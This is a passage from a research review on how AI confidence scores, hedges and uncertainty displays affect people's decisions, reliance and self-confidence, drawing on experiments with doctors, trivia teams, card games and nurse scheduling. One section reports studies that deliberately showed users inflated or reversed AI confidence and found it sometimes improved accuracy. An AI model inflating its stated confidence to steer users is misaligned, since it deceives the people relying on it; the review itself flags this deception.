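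A calibrated score can violate the condition because calibration only requires the score to be right on average over all cases that receive it, whatever the user believes about each case. Imagine that one pile of playing cards is 75% red and another of equal size is 45% red, and an AI gives a 60% chance of drawing a red card from either. The AI is perfectly calibrated over the two piles together. Now suppose a player sees a few cards from each pile and, by chance, the 45% pile looks redder. The AI's confidence is the same for both piles, but the player is more confident of drawing red from the pile with fewer red cards. The alignment error is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30.

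The best strategy would be to guess red for the 75% pile and black for the other, which would be right 65% of the time on average. But the 75% pile looks less red to the player, and a player who guesses red for that pile will also guess red for the one that looks redder. Such a player can do no better than guess red both times and be right 60% of the time. Without further information, the player can't discover that their impression is backwards.

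The 2025 experiment turned this into a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's percentage and could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point, a wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth £0.12. The AI was calibrated by design because, for each percentage it gave, one pile had more red cards than that percentage implied and another had fewer by the same amount.

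The researchers changed the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. In one version, the visible cards were biased towards the AI's percentage, so piles that were redder than the AI indicated looked less red than they were. In another, the cards were biased away from it, and in a third they were unbiased. Each version had about 100 players. Another 100 saw cards biased towards the AI's percentage, but the researchers had adjusted the percentages to improve alignment.

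| Visible cards | Maximum alignment error | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's percentage | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased away from it | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| No bias | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased towards it, with adjusted percentages | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The group with the worst alignment had a better calibrated AI than the two groups with good alignment. Yet when players' first guess was not the best one, players in the two well-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely than those in the worst-aligned group to end up with the best guess. A developer who compared these three systems by calibration error alone would have chosen the one that helped these players least.

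Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated that a perfectly rational player could have done almost equally well in each group, so differences in the best possible performance can't account for the 15-point gap. But alignment may not explain all of it either, because the biased cards also affected how often the AI could correct a mistake. When the visible cards leaned towards the AI's percentage and suggested the wrong colour, the AI sometimes suggested the same wrong colour, whereas when they leaned away from the percentage and misled the player, the AI suggested the right one. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the AI being right where the player was wrong.

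The adjusted percentages give a cleaner comparison, because the players who saw them had the same kinds of piles and the same biased cards as the poorly aligned group. The researchers collected games from 302 other people and sorted them into four levels of player confidence. Within each level, they replaced the AI's percentages with the actual share of red cards in the piles. This is a form of *multicalibration*, which means making a score accurate within several groups as well as on average. The adjustment raised the share of best guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence for this increase was strong for players whose first guess had been right but weak for those whose first guess had been wrong.

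A two-point gain is modest for such a demanding procedure. To copy it, a hospital would have to record doctors' confidence before showing them the model's, and collect enough outcomes at each level of confidence to make the adjustment. Doctors with different levels of experience might need different adjustments. The researchers expect larger gains from more data and finer categories, which is plausible because their adjustment removed less than half of the alignment error.

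### Prediction sets

A system can give a *prediction set* instead of one answer with a percentage. This is a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The list is short when the model is confident in one answer and longer when it isn't, so its length shows the uncertainty.

The standard way to build such lists is *conformal prediction*. Suppose developers have 99 past cases with known answers. For each case, they record the probability the model assigned to the right answer. They then set a cut-off that 90 of those 99 probabilities reach. For a new case, the system lists every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off. If the new cases come from the same population as the old ones, the list will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, although the lists will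 be longer if the model is poor.

In the plant-and-animal experiment, the AI always listed five names, whether the image was easy or hard, while a prediction set would have shown one or two names for the easy images. The list included the right name for 27 of the 32 images, or 84%.

A list helps only if people choose well from it. Suppose the lists contain the right answer in 90 of 100 cases, and the model's top choice is right in 80. A user who always chooses from the list must pick the right answer in 80 of those 90 cases, or 89%, to match the model. When only two diagnoses are possible, a user given a list of both must rely on their own judgement. If the model gave Dr Ames and Dr Brook one diagnosis for each high-confidence case and both diagnoses for the rest, the lists would contain the right answer for 97 of 100 patients, but Dr Ames would still get 85 right and Dr Brook 79.

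Lists help more when there are many possible answers, because the model can narrow the options and the person can choose among them. Someone who couldn't name a plant unaided might recognise it among three suggestions. But the 90% rate is an average, so, like calibration, it can hide worse performance on some kinds of cases. If the lists contained the right answer for 95% of 80 patients with common conditions and 70% of 20 patients with rare ones, the overall rate would be 90%. A doctor who relied on that figure would trust the lists too much for rare conditions.

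### Warnings that miss the errors

A user who knows things the model doesn't still needs some indication of when to use that knowledge. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with recordings of a puzzle that a person and an AI, GPT-4.1, had solved together. The person could see the target pattern, and the AI could see the 24 available pieces. The person described a piece, and the AI placed one and replied with a short message. The 210 participants took the place of the person giving instructions and decided whether to accept each placement or do something else, such as undo it or ask for an explanation. Only about 36% of the placements were correct.

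Each participant saw one kind of message. Some read the AI's original replies, which tended to be vague. Others read replies with a precise description of the piece, and two more groups read these precise replies with hedges added to some of them. In one of these two groups, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong placements and none of the correct ones. In the other, replies included a hedge whenever the AI's stated beliefs were spread widely over the pieces. A final group read the original replies but could also see the board. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two columns and the share of placements that were correct, 36%.

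| What people saw | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements | Right decision overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 79% | 78% | about 42% |
| Reply with description | 79% | 57% | about 56% |
| Description, hedges on real errors | 74% | 36% | about 67% |
| Description, hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | about 54% |
| Original reply, board visible | 65% | 30% | about 68% |

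Well-placed hedges helped participants almost as much as seeing the board. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty sounded just as doubtful to participants but did not improve their decisions. These hedges fell on 29 wrong placements and 13 correct ones, little better than hedging at random when 64% of placements are wrong. When a hedge fell on a correct placement, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. Participants also accepted slightly more of the unhedged errors (62% compared with 56%), perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance, but that difference could easily be chance.

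In the study, the AI's uncertainty did not distinguish correct placements from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.5). A newer model might not have done much better. In a larger set of turns from the same puzzle, Poelitz and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.66 for the three models they tested, including GPT-5.5. When several similar pieces were available, the models made many more mistakes, but their uncertainty hardly rose. They tended to be almost as confident when they chose a lookalike as when they chose the right piece.

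Much of the benefit in this experiment came from the precise descriptions, which contained no confidence information. People knew which piece they had meant, so they could spot many errors themselves when told clearly what the AI had picked. In a task like this, helping people compare the AI's action with what they know may be more useful than telling them how sure the AI is.

### Experts who had better evidence than the score

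Expert users may find other evidence more useful than a confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI systems. For the questions teams answered together, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points.

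The players' first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time. A team that always knew which of its two AIs to follow would have reached only 77.6%, so the people clearly contributed. The writers had designed the questions to make this possible by mixing precise facts, which people find hard to recall, with indirect cultural references, which the AI systems often missed.

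Confidence scores had little to do with this success. One of the researchers, who had experience of trivia tournaments, watched recordings and noted the reasons teams gave for revising or keeping an answer. Teams cited agreement with or between the AIs in 55% of decisions and their own knowledge in 35%. They cited confidence in only 2%, and those decisions were right 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they cited their own knowledge. Confidence also did not strongly predict whether a team switched its answer. But players may have been influenced by scores they never mentioned, and the study didn't assign scores at random, so it can't show what would have happened without them.

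The scores were hard to use because different people had built the systems, so a 90% from one did not mean the same as a 90% from another. When a question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Following the higher score would have given the wrong answer, but the team had already thought of nitrogen and kept it. Gor and colleagues recommend putting the scores of different systems on a common scale, especially for cases where the systems disagree.

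Agreement can also mislead, and a second opinion is much less useful when its source tends to make the same mistakes. When players started with a wrong answer and one AI repeated it, they failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

### Confident accusations that people reject

People sometimes overrule a model when they can add very little to its judgement. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 participants read ten accounts of events such as car accidents and rated how likely each was to be true. With each account they saw a judgement from what they believed was a lie-detecting AI, on a scale from a confident "lie" to a confident "truthful". The AI was fictitious, and its judgements were right 54% or 89% of the time, depending on the group.

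The more confident the 89% AI was that someone had lied, the further people moved away from its judgement, although the researchers had expected high confidence to keep them closer to it. Across both groups, participants moved an average of 19 points towards "truthful" on a 100-point scale after the AI judged a statement to be a lie, but only 5 points towards "lie" after it judged one to be truthful.

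Some of this pattern comes from the way the study measured disagreement. A very confident accusation is at the end of the scale, so even someone who ignored the AI and always gave the same middling answer would appear to move further from it than from a less confident one. But that person would also appear to move further from confident judgements of truthfulness, and participants did not when the researchers measured the size of their changes regardless of direction. They seem to have been particularly reluctant to accept accusations.

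That reluctance probably made people's ratings less accurate. The researchers measured how well each set of ratings separated true accounts from false ones, using the same kind of scale as AUROC. The 89% AI scored 0.90 alone, and the people who saw its judgements scored 0.76. They must have moved some lies above some true accounts, because a general preference for calling statements truthful would have raised every rating by the same amount and left their order unchanged. Those who saw the 54% AI scored 0.57, about the same as the AI itself.

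People should have deferred to the AI. Loconte and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which people detect lies no better than chance, and someone who is right half the time will be less accurate on average if they overrule an AI that is right 89% of the time. Yet participants in the 89% group rated themselves slightly above the AI on average. The researchers also suggest that people presume honesty unless they have strong reasons for suspicion, and that they want to avoid the social consequences of a false accusation.

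The experiment is less informative about confidence scores themselves. No participant saw the AI's judgements without confidence levels, so we can't tell whether showing them made decisions worse. The researchers also assigned the levels at random, so high-confidence judgements were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones, and participants lost nothing by ignoring the levels. Participants went wrong when they departed from the judgements of an accurate AI.

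### Trust and speed without accuracy

A clinical study from July 2026, *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, had a favourable result but left much unknown. Duan, Wang and colleagues built a model that outlines infected tissue on MRI scans of the spine and produces a coloured map of where the outline may be wrong. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 cases, half with the map and half without.

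With the map, the physicians' average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their rating of the outlines' quality rose from 3.4 to 3.7. They also spent 39 seconds on each case instead of 45. The study did not measure whether they corrected more of the errors, made better diagnoses or planned surgery differently. It deliberately included ten good outlines, ten middling ones and ten poor ones. Ideally, the map would have raised trust in the good outlines and lowered it in the poor ones, but the paper reports only averages across all the outlines. The quicker review could mean that physicians went straight to the doubtful areas, or that the map made them less careful.

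The uncertainty map itself seems to contain useful information. On 50 patients from hospitals that had not supplied training data, a warning threshold on the model's average uncertainty caught 84% of the unreliable outlines, and about 80% of the reliable ones fell below it. Duan and colleagues suggest sending low-uncertainty cases on to automatic measurement and the others to a senior physician. About one in ten of the cases that passed would still have an unreliable outline. The proposal also assumes that senior physicians do better than the model on high-uncertainty cases, but the study did not test this.

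Trust rose most among the junior physicians, by 0.9 points, and least among the most senior, by 0.4, though each level had only three physicians. The researchers take this as a sign that less experienced doctors benefit most. It could equally be a reason for caution, because junior doctors may be least able to tell when higher trust is a mistake.

Schauer and Schnurr (2025) registered an experiment, *Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification*, whose design is better suited to the question. They planned to have 600 people sort loan applicants into three credit categories with help from an AI that is right about 71% of the time. Each participant would see certainty scores, explanations, both or neither. Everyone would first do the task without the AI, on cases where its certainty was high and on cases where it was low. The researchers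 could then compare how well people judge the low-certainty cases by themselves with how much they gain from seeing the scores. The April 2025 registry entry contains no results.

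## Misleading confidence and its effect on users' confidence in themselves

A confidence score can mislead even people who read it correctly. If a model gives 90% to diagnoses that turn out right 70% of the time, a doctor who takes the number at face value will accept too many of them. If the model gives the same diagnoses 50%, she will reject good advice. Researchers have studied both errors by distorting scores on purpose, and one team found that exaggerated confidence improved people's decisions. After working with a confident model, people may also become surer of their own answers without getting more of them right.

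### High confidence in wrong answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles with help from an AI. Participants first chose one of five answers by themselves. They then saw the AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was really a script that answered half the puzzles correctly, compared with about 26% for people working alone in a pilot study.

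On eight puzzles the AI's confidence label matched its answer, with high confidence when it was right or low confidence when it was wrong. The researchers reversed the labels on seven puzzles, and on the other five the AI expressed medium confidence. Seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (95% interval: 18 to 23) on the puzzles with matching labels, but by only 2 points (0 to 4) on those with reversed labels.

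Overconfidence made people more likely to give up right answers, and underconfidence made them more likely to keep wrong ones. When the AI gave a wrong answer to people who had started out right, the odds ratio for switching to it rather than keeping their own answer was 0.46 when the AI's confidence was high and 0.14 when it was low. When the AI gave a right answer with low confidence, most people who had started out wrong kept their own answer. The odds ratio for keeping it rather than switching was 6.29, compared with 0.54 when the AI's confidence was high. Underconfidence probably led to the loss of more correct answers here because the puzzles were so hard that many more people started out wrong than right. Among skilled users, overconfidence might do more damage.

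The 20-point and 2-point gains both come from the same AI, so they don't compare a good system with a bad one. People tended to follow high confidence and discount low confidence, and they gained where the confidence label matched the answer. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so advice may simply have had more room to help on the puzzles with matching labels.

Participants rated the AI's advice as slightly more useful when the confidence labels matched (2.21 out of 4, compared with 2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch on the other puzzles. They may also have recognised some right answers once they saw them, as people often do with puzzles. The level of confidence shown had a much larger effect on these ratings, which averaged 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

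### Scores that are too high or too low on average

A more common fault is a score that is somewhat too high or too low on average. Li, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of such scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), with 126 people who judged which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

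| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Confidence scores that were ten points too high or too low removed at least about 40% of the benefit. The group with the overconfident AI adopted more advice than the group with accurate scores but gained less from it. Much of the extra advice must therefore have been wrong, and the researchers' measure of following wrong advice rose from 28% to 41%.

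Few participants noticed that the AI's confidence was misleading. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one described its confidence correctly, and most of the others thought it was about right. Trust ratings did not differ between the groups.

In a second experiment with 126 people, the researchers told participants during practice whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right. Participants also learned whether each answer was correct and how the AI had done overall. About a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI still could not describe its fault.

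People who knew that the AI was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. They trusted its predictions less than the uninformed group did (4.4 compared with 5.2 on the researchers' scale), although its accuracy had not changed. Trust also fell among people who learned that their AI was underconfident, even though they had reason to follow it more. The warning and feedback did not significantly improve joint results in either case. Participants seem to have concluded that an AI with inaccurate confidence must also make poor predictions. They had only a short practice phase, and people with longer experience may learn to adjust for the inaccurate confidence.

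### The case for exaggerated confidence

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported that people made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Their explanation is that people make too little use of advice. Participants changed their responses after only about half of the suggestions they saw, even counting small shifts in confidence. If people give an accurate adviser too little weight, exaggerating its confidence could bring that weight closer to what it should be.

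The researchers collected several thousand responses to two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic and how much a person earned. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider and could then move their marker. They knew the advice was about 80% accurate but never learned whether particular answers were right. The "AI" was really the average response of earlier participants, which made it less confident on hard questions and roughly calibrated overall (ECE 0.074).

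The researchers then trained two small neural networks on these responses, one to predict whether a person would change their response and the other to predict by how much. With this simulated user, they searched for the best way to adjust the AI's confidence, using the formula

shown confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α*L* + β))

Here *L* is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence *p* in its preferred answer, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). If α is 1 and β is 0, the confidence stays the same. If both are 1, 50% becomes 73%, 60% becomes 80% and 80% becomes 92%. The search produced a large β, so even advice with low original confidence appeared fairly confident. The adjustment never changed the AI's recommended answer or the ranking of its advice by confidence.

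Finally, the researchers recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration raised final accuracy in nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings task and 1.7 on the cities task. The improvement across both countries was statistically reliable (p = 0.009).

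A simple calculation shows when this can work. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients on a yes-or-no question, and the model is right about 70 of them. If the doctor accepts its answer half the time, choosing at random, she gets 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50 right. If exaggerated confidence persuades her to accept 70% of its answers, she gets 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 right. The gain is the increase in acceptance multiplied by the difference between the number of disagreements the model gets right and the number she gets right:

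0.2 × (70 − 30) = 8

If the doctor were right about 60 of the disagreements, the same change would leave her with four fewer correct answers, since 0.2 × (40 − 60) = −4. Exaggerating the model's confidence therefore helps when the model is usually right in disagreements and users accept too little of its advice. Both conditions seem to have held in these experiments. In the final American test, the advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, while people in the first round had been right 64% to 73% of the time before seeing advice. The gains were larger in the tasks with more accurate advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, who might be right more often when they disagree with the model.

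The calculation also assumes that the doctor accepts advice at random, whereas an accurate score is supposed to help her choose which advice to accept. In the city-photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, the overconfident AI led people to adopt more advice, but the extra advice was too often wrong. A higher score may also have little effect on people who pay attention to other evidence. Gor and colleagues found that the influence of the AI's confidence on the trivia players depended substantially on the quality of its explanation.

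Fregosi and colleagues gave some wrong answers high confidence and some right answers low confidence, which removed most of the score's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They see their results as a warning against exaggeration, which their experiment didn't test. Vodrahalli and colleagues made the score less calibrated but preserved the order of its values, so users could still tell stronger advice from weaker.

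Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried an adjustment based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks. According to this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. The perceived probability is

w(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

Earlier research estimated γ = 0.71 for Americans. At that value, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. A system would have to show about 91% for a true chance of 80% to feel like 80%. The researchers therefore moved calibrated probabilities closer to 0% or 100% before showing them.

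In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve loans. Calibration alone reduced the rain forecasts' expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 but hardly affected how closely people's ratings followed the predictions. When the researchers also applied the adjustment, people's ratings followed the predictions more closely in both experiments. Their stated trust did not change. The results don't show that people decided better, because there is no single right response to a 30% chance of rain, and the paper does not report how accurate the loan decisions were.

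Exaggeration also deceives users. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI in their experiments could mislead people, and they say that their method is not currently suitable for practical use. In a less cautious article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, Zou is quoted as saying that an uncalibrated AI that seems confident "ends up being more beneficial for the human user". The experiments support this claim only for tasks like the ones they used.

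A false confidence score matters more when one possible mistake is worse than the other. A participant deciding which of two periods a painting comes from only needs to know which is more likely. A patient considering surgery with serious side effects might accept it at a 92% chance of cancer but ask for another test at 80%. If the doctor repeats an exaggerated 92%, the patient decides based on false information. Even an adjustment meant to give people the right impression will mislead anyone who takes the score literally or compares it with another system's.

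The benefit may also disappear once users find out that the confidence is exaggerated. Participants in the exaggeration experiments never learned which answers were right, and the experiments did not track how their behaviour changed over time. A doctor would eventually see biopsy results. If she reacted like the people who learned that their AI was overconfident, she would start to distrust its predictions as well as its confidence. A hospital could instead keep the scores accurate and try to reduce under-reliance by telling doctors how often they had been wrong to overrule the model. None of these experiments compared that approach with exaggeration.

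### How users' self-confidence moves towards the AI's

Psychologists have found that when people make decisions together, their levels of confidence become more alike, and that some of this effect remains when they work alone again. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked whether people's confidence also moves towards an AI's. They had 270 people in the United States predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and years of education. Each participant answered 120 questions in three stages of 40:

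- In the first stage, they worked alone and stated their confidence in each answer, from 51% to 100%.
- In the second, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 32 of the 40 questions (80%), and its average confidence was 80.4%.
- In the third, they worked alone again.

In the second stage, some participants had the AI as an adviser and made the final decision themselves. Others had it as a peer, and the computer chose whichever answer had the higher confidence. The rest were supervisors who watched while the AI's answer became the final decision. Half of the people in each arrangement learned after every question whether their answer was right.

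Participants stated their confidence before seeing the AI's, so the AI's confidence on one question could affect only the confidence they stated on later questions. The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's 80.4%. The table shows how much this gap shrank compared with the first stage, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

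| | While working with the AI | Afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| No outcome feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With outcome feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not statistically reliable) |

About 70% of the overall change in people's confidence in themselves remained after the AI was gone. Outcome feedback reduced the effect by a small but statistically reliable amount (p = 0.024), probably because it reminded people how often they were wrong. The AI's role made no detectable difference, so watching a confident system may be enough to change people's confidence.

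The experiment can't fully separate movement towards the AI's confidence from a general rise in confidence. Most participants started less confident than the AI, so anything that made them more confident would also have narrowed the gap. Practice could have done this, and there was no comparison group that completed the second stage without an AI. Some people who started more confident than the AI became less confident, which suggests that a general rise wasn't the only effect, but people who give unusually high ratings often give lower ones the next time anyway. A stronger test would be to randomly assign people to AIs with high or low average confidence and check whether the two groups' own confidence moved in different directions.

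### What this does to users' calibration

Participants were right 64% of the time on average, and their accuracy did not change reliably between stages. Confidence of about 80% was justified for an AI that was right 80% of the time, but not for the participants. Suppose someone who is right 64% of the time starts with an average confidence of 72%. If working with the AI raises this to 76%, their overconfidence grows from 8 percentage points to 12.

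During the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence closer to the AI's would make their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it would help them. The remaining 44 were underconfident, and becoming more confident would help them until their confidence exceeded their accuracy. A calibrated AI can therefore worsen the calibration of users who are less accurate than it is.

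In the first stage, more confident participants tended to be slightly more accurate (*r* = 0.17). This relationship was no longer detectable in the second stage (*r* = 0.06) or the third (*r* = 0.03). Li and colleagues interpret this as worse calibration, but the original correlation was weak, and they don't report a test of whether the decline was reliable.

Poorly calibrated participants also benefited less from the AI. When it was their adviser, they rejected more of its correct advice (*r* = 0.34) and their final decisions were less accurate (*r* = −0.22), although they also followed less of its wrong advice. When the AI was a peer, poor calibration correlated more strongly with low accuracy (*r* = −0.43). This follows from the rule for choosing answers, because a person 85% sure of a wrong answer overrules an AI 80% sure of the right one. These correlations don't show that the AI's influence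 caused the errors, since some people may have been poorly calibrated from the start.

The participants with an AI adviser also stated their confidence in their final decisions. On average, it differed from the AI's confidence by 3.0 points, whereas their confidence in their first answers had differed by 7.9 points. Matching the AI's confidence is reasonable when someone adopts the answer of a calibrated AI, because that confidence is then a good estimate of how likely the final answer is to be right. It becomes a problem when people carry the same confidence over to answers they reach alone.

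*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) used income predictions. In its first study, 116 of 128 participants were overconfident and one was underconfident. In the second, 159 people learned how well calibrated they were and then answered 20 more questions. Without an AI, knowing this did not improve their accuracy or calibration.

Cau and Spano found that participants who answered first and then saw an AI's advice were more accurate and better calibrated than those without an AI. But these gains came from excessive agreement with the AI's answers and confidence, not from critical assessment of its advice. Someone who copies a calibrated AI's answers and confidence will look well calibrated on those questions, but may be no better at judging their own answers when the AI is unavailable.

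### Confidence without a score, and among specialists

People can become more confident in themselves after using an AI that shows no confidence score. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In one study, 200 people could request a plan written by GPT-4. In another, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive such a plan or not. Receiving one increased people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI.

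The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan. People who chose to get or rely on the AI's advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. The instructions had warned them that AI systems can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. The study did not vary how confident the AI sounded, so it can't show what a confidence display would have added. But it suggests that some of the rise in self-confidence in the income experiment could have come from working with an AI, whatever confidence it displayed.

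A displayed confidence score may have a small effect on specialists' confidence in themselves. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 116 clinicians diagnose skin lesions from images. When clinicians could see the AI's certainty, their average confidence in their own diagnoses was 7.82 for images where the AI was confident and 7.69 where it was uncertain (p = 0.039). When the AI's certainty was hidden, the averages for the same images were 7.54 and 7.47, and the difference was not statistically significant.

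The difference was thus larger when clinicians saw the AI's certainty (0.13, up from 0.07), but the researchers did not test whether that increase was reliable. Some difference would be natural anyway, because a lesion that is ambiguous for the AI may also be ambiguous for a doctor. The AI's certainty had no detectable effect on how much clinicians trusted its decisions.

Clinicians' confidence rose more, by about 12%, when the researchers showed them explanations of the AI's diagnoses together with its certainty. Their accuracy went only from 72.3% to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. In the income experiment, too, people became surer of their answers without a reliable improvement in accuracy.

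### When lower confidence is a benefit

An uncertainty display can also make people less confident. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.00 on average when the forecast was a single line and 3.94 when the tool added a shaded band for uncertainty, a statistically reliable drop. When the tool also showed how past forecasts had compared with actual outcomes, the average was 4.44, which did not differ reliably from either other average.

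Participants may have become less confident for the wrong reasons, because many misread the uncertainty bands. When asked which day had the most or least uncertainty, they often chose the band's highest or lowest point instead of looking at its width, even though an explanatory note was available. One participant asked how the forecast differed from its uncertainty. Confidence partly recovered with the version that showed past performance, but that version always came last, so the recovery may reflect practice. One participant reported feeling more confident by the third attempt.

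The display did not clearly help or harm performance on the basic questions, such as which days needed a change of staffing. Participants answered that question well with every version. Their confidence was unrelated to how well they did. But the study could not show whether the doubt led to better schedules, because the questions did not require participants to use the uncertainty in a decision and the researchers had drawn the bands by hand.

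Lower confidence is useful if it applies to the decisions that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a ward manager makes 100 daily staffing decisions, is 90% confident in each and gets 75 right. A display that reduced her confidence to 75% every day would make her calibrated on average, but it would not show her which days were riskier. A better display might leave her 85% confident on 60 ordinary days, when she is right 51 times, and 60% confident on 40 unpredictable days, when she is right 24 times. She would still get 75 right, but she would know when to arrange a standby nurse. If she mistook a peak in the forecast for high uncertainty, she might arrange the standby for the wrong day.

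A manager also needs to be able to act on the uncertainty. One participant in the scheduling study said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan extra staff. Another asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" If a manager has no spare staff and no time to investigate, a less certain forecast may only make her hesitate before making the same decision.

A general drop in confidence could still help in tasks where most people are overconfident, as nearly all of Cau and Spano's participants were. It would make an overconfident person more willing to consider advice, but could lead someone who already doubted a sound judgement to abandon it. The ward staff's average of 3.94 instead of 5.00 is consistent with either effect. Researchers would need to compare people's confidence with the outcome of each decision to find out which effect a display produces.

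## Whether users feel more responsible when they see the model's confidence

Suppose two doctors each accept a cancer model's "no cancer" prediction, and both patients turn out to have a tumour. One doctor saw only the prediction, and the other also saw a confidence score. Either doctor might feel more responsible for the mistake than the other.

If the score was 60%, the doctor who saw it knew that the model could easily be wrong. She had a reason to order a biopsy and decided against it, so she may feel that the decision was hers. If the score was 95%, she may feel less responsible than the doctor who saw no score, because she can tell herself that anyone would have accepted a prediction with that score. The same display might therefore make users feel more responsible for some decisions and less responsible for others, depending on the score.

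Doubt might also make people want less responsibility. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (2026), which did not involve AI, reports that people were less confident when they were responsible for others than when they decided for themselves alone, whether or not they performed worse. This loss of confidence was the main reason they avoided responsibility. The ward managers and other hospital staff studied by Rollwagen and colleagues became less confident when they saw the uncertainty in a staffing forecast. Showing uncertainty might make a manager feel that the decision is hers but also more eager to hand it to someone else.

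No known experiment has tested these predictions directly by randomly varying whether people see a confidence score for each model output and then asking how responsible they feel. Researchers who study confidence displays have usually measured other outcomes, such as accuracy, reliance and how useful people found the advice (Fregosi and colleagues) or people's confidence in themselves (Li and colleagues). The available evidence is about related questions, such as whether people feel in control and how much they contribute to a decision.

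### The closest test

In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (Vantrepotte et al., 2022), participants watched a cloud of dots drift left or right among randomly moving dots and had to avoid it by pressing the correct arrow key. On some trials they chose the direction themselves, and on others an assistance system chose it and they had to press the key it indicated. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the system's confidence, shown as a number from 0 to 100 for each direction.

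Participants had a stronger sense of agency, or feeling of control, when they saw the system's confidence. They were also more confident in the decision, performed better and rated the system more favourably. This seems to support the idea that a confidence display gives the user back control of the decision.

But the sense of agency was also stronger when the system imposed the choice. Vantrepotte and colleagues attribute this to the lighter mental load of not having to decide. Having no say in a direction is unlikely to have made people feel more responsible for it, so the stronger sense of agency that came with the confidence display may not have been a rise in felt responsibility either.

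Part of the explanation may be that people feel more in control when they succeed. In an earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, people moved a dot towards a target while a computer ignored their incorrect commands. They felt more in control than people whose every command counted, even though they had less control. In the 2022 experiment, people also had a stronger sense of agency in the conditions where they did better. They also reported putting less effort into controlling the task when they saw the system's confidence.

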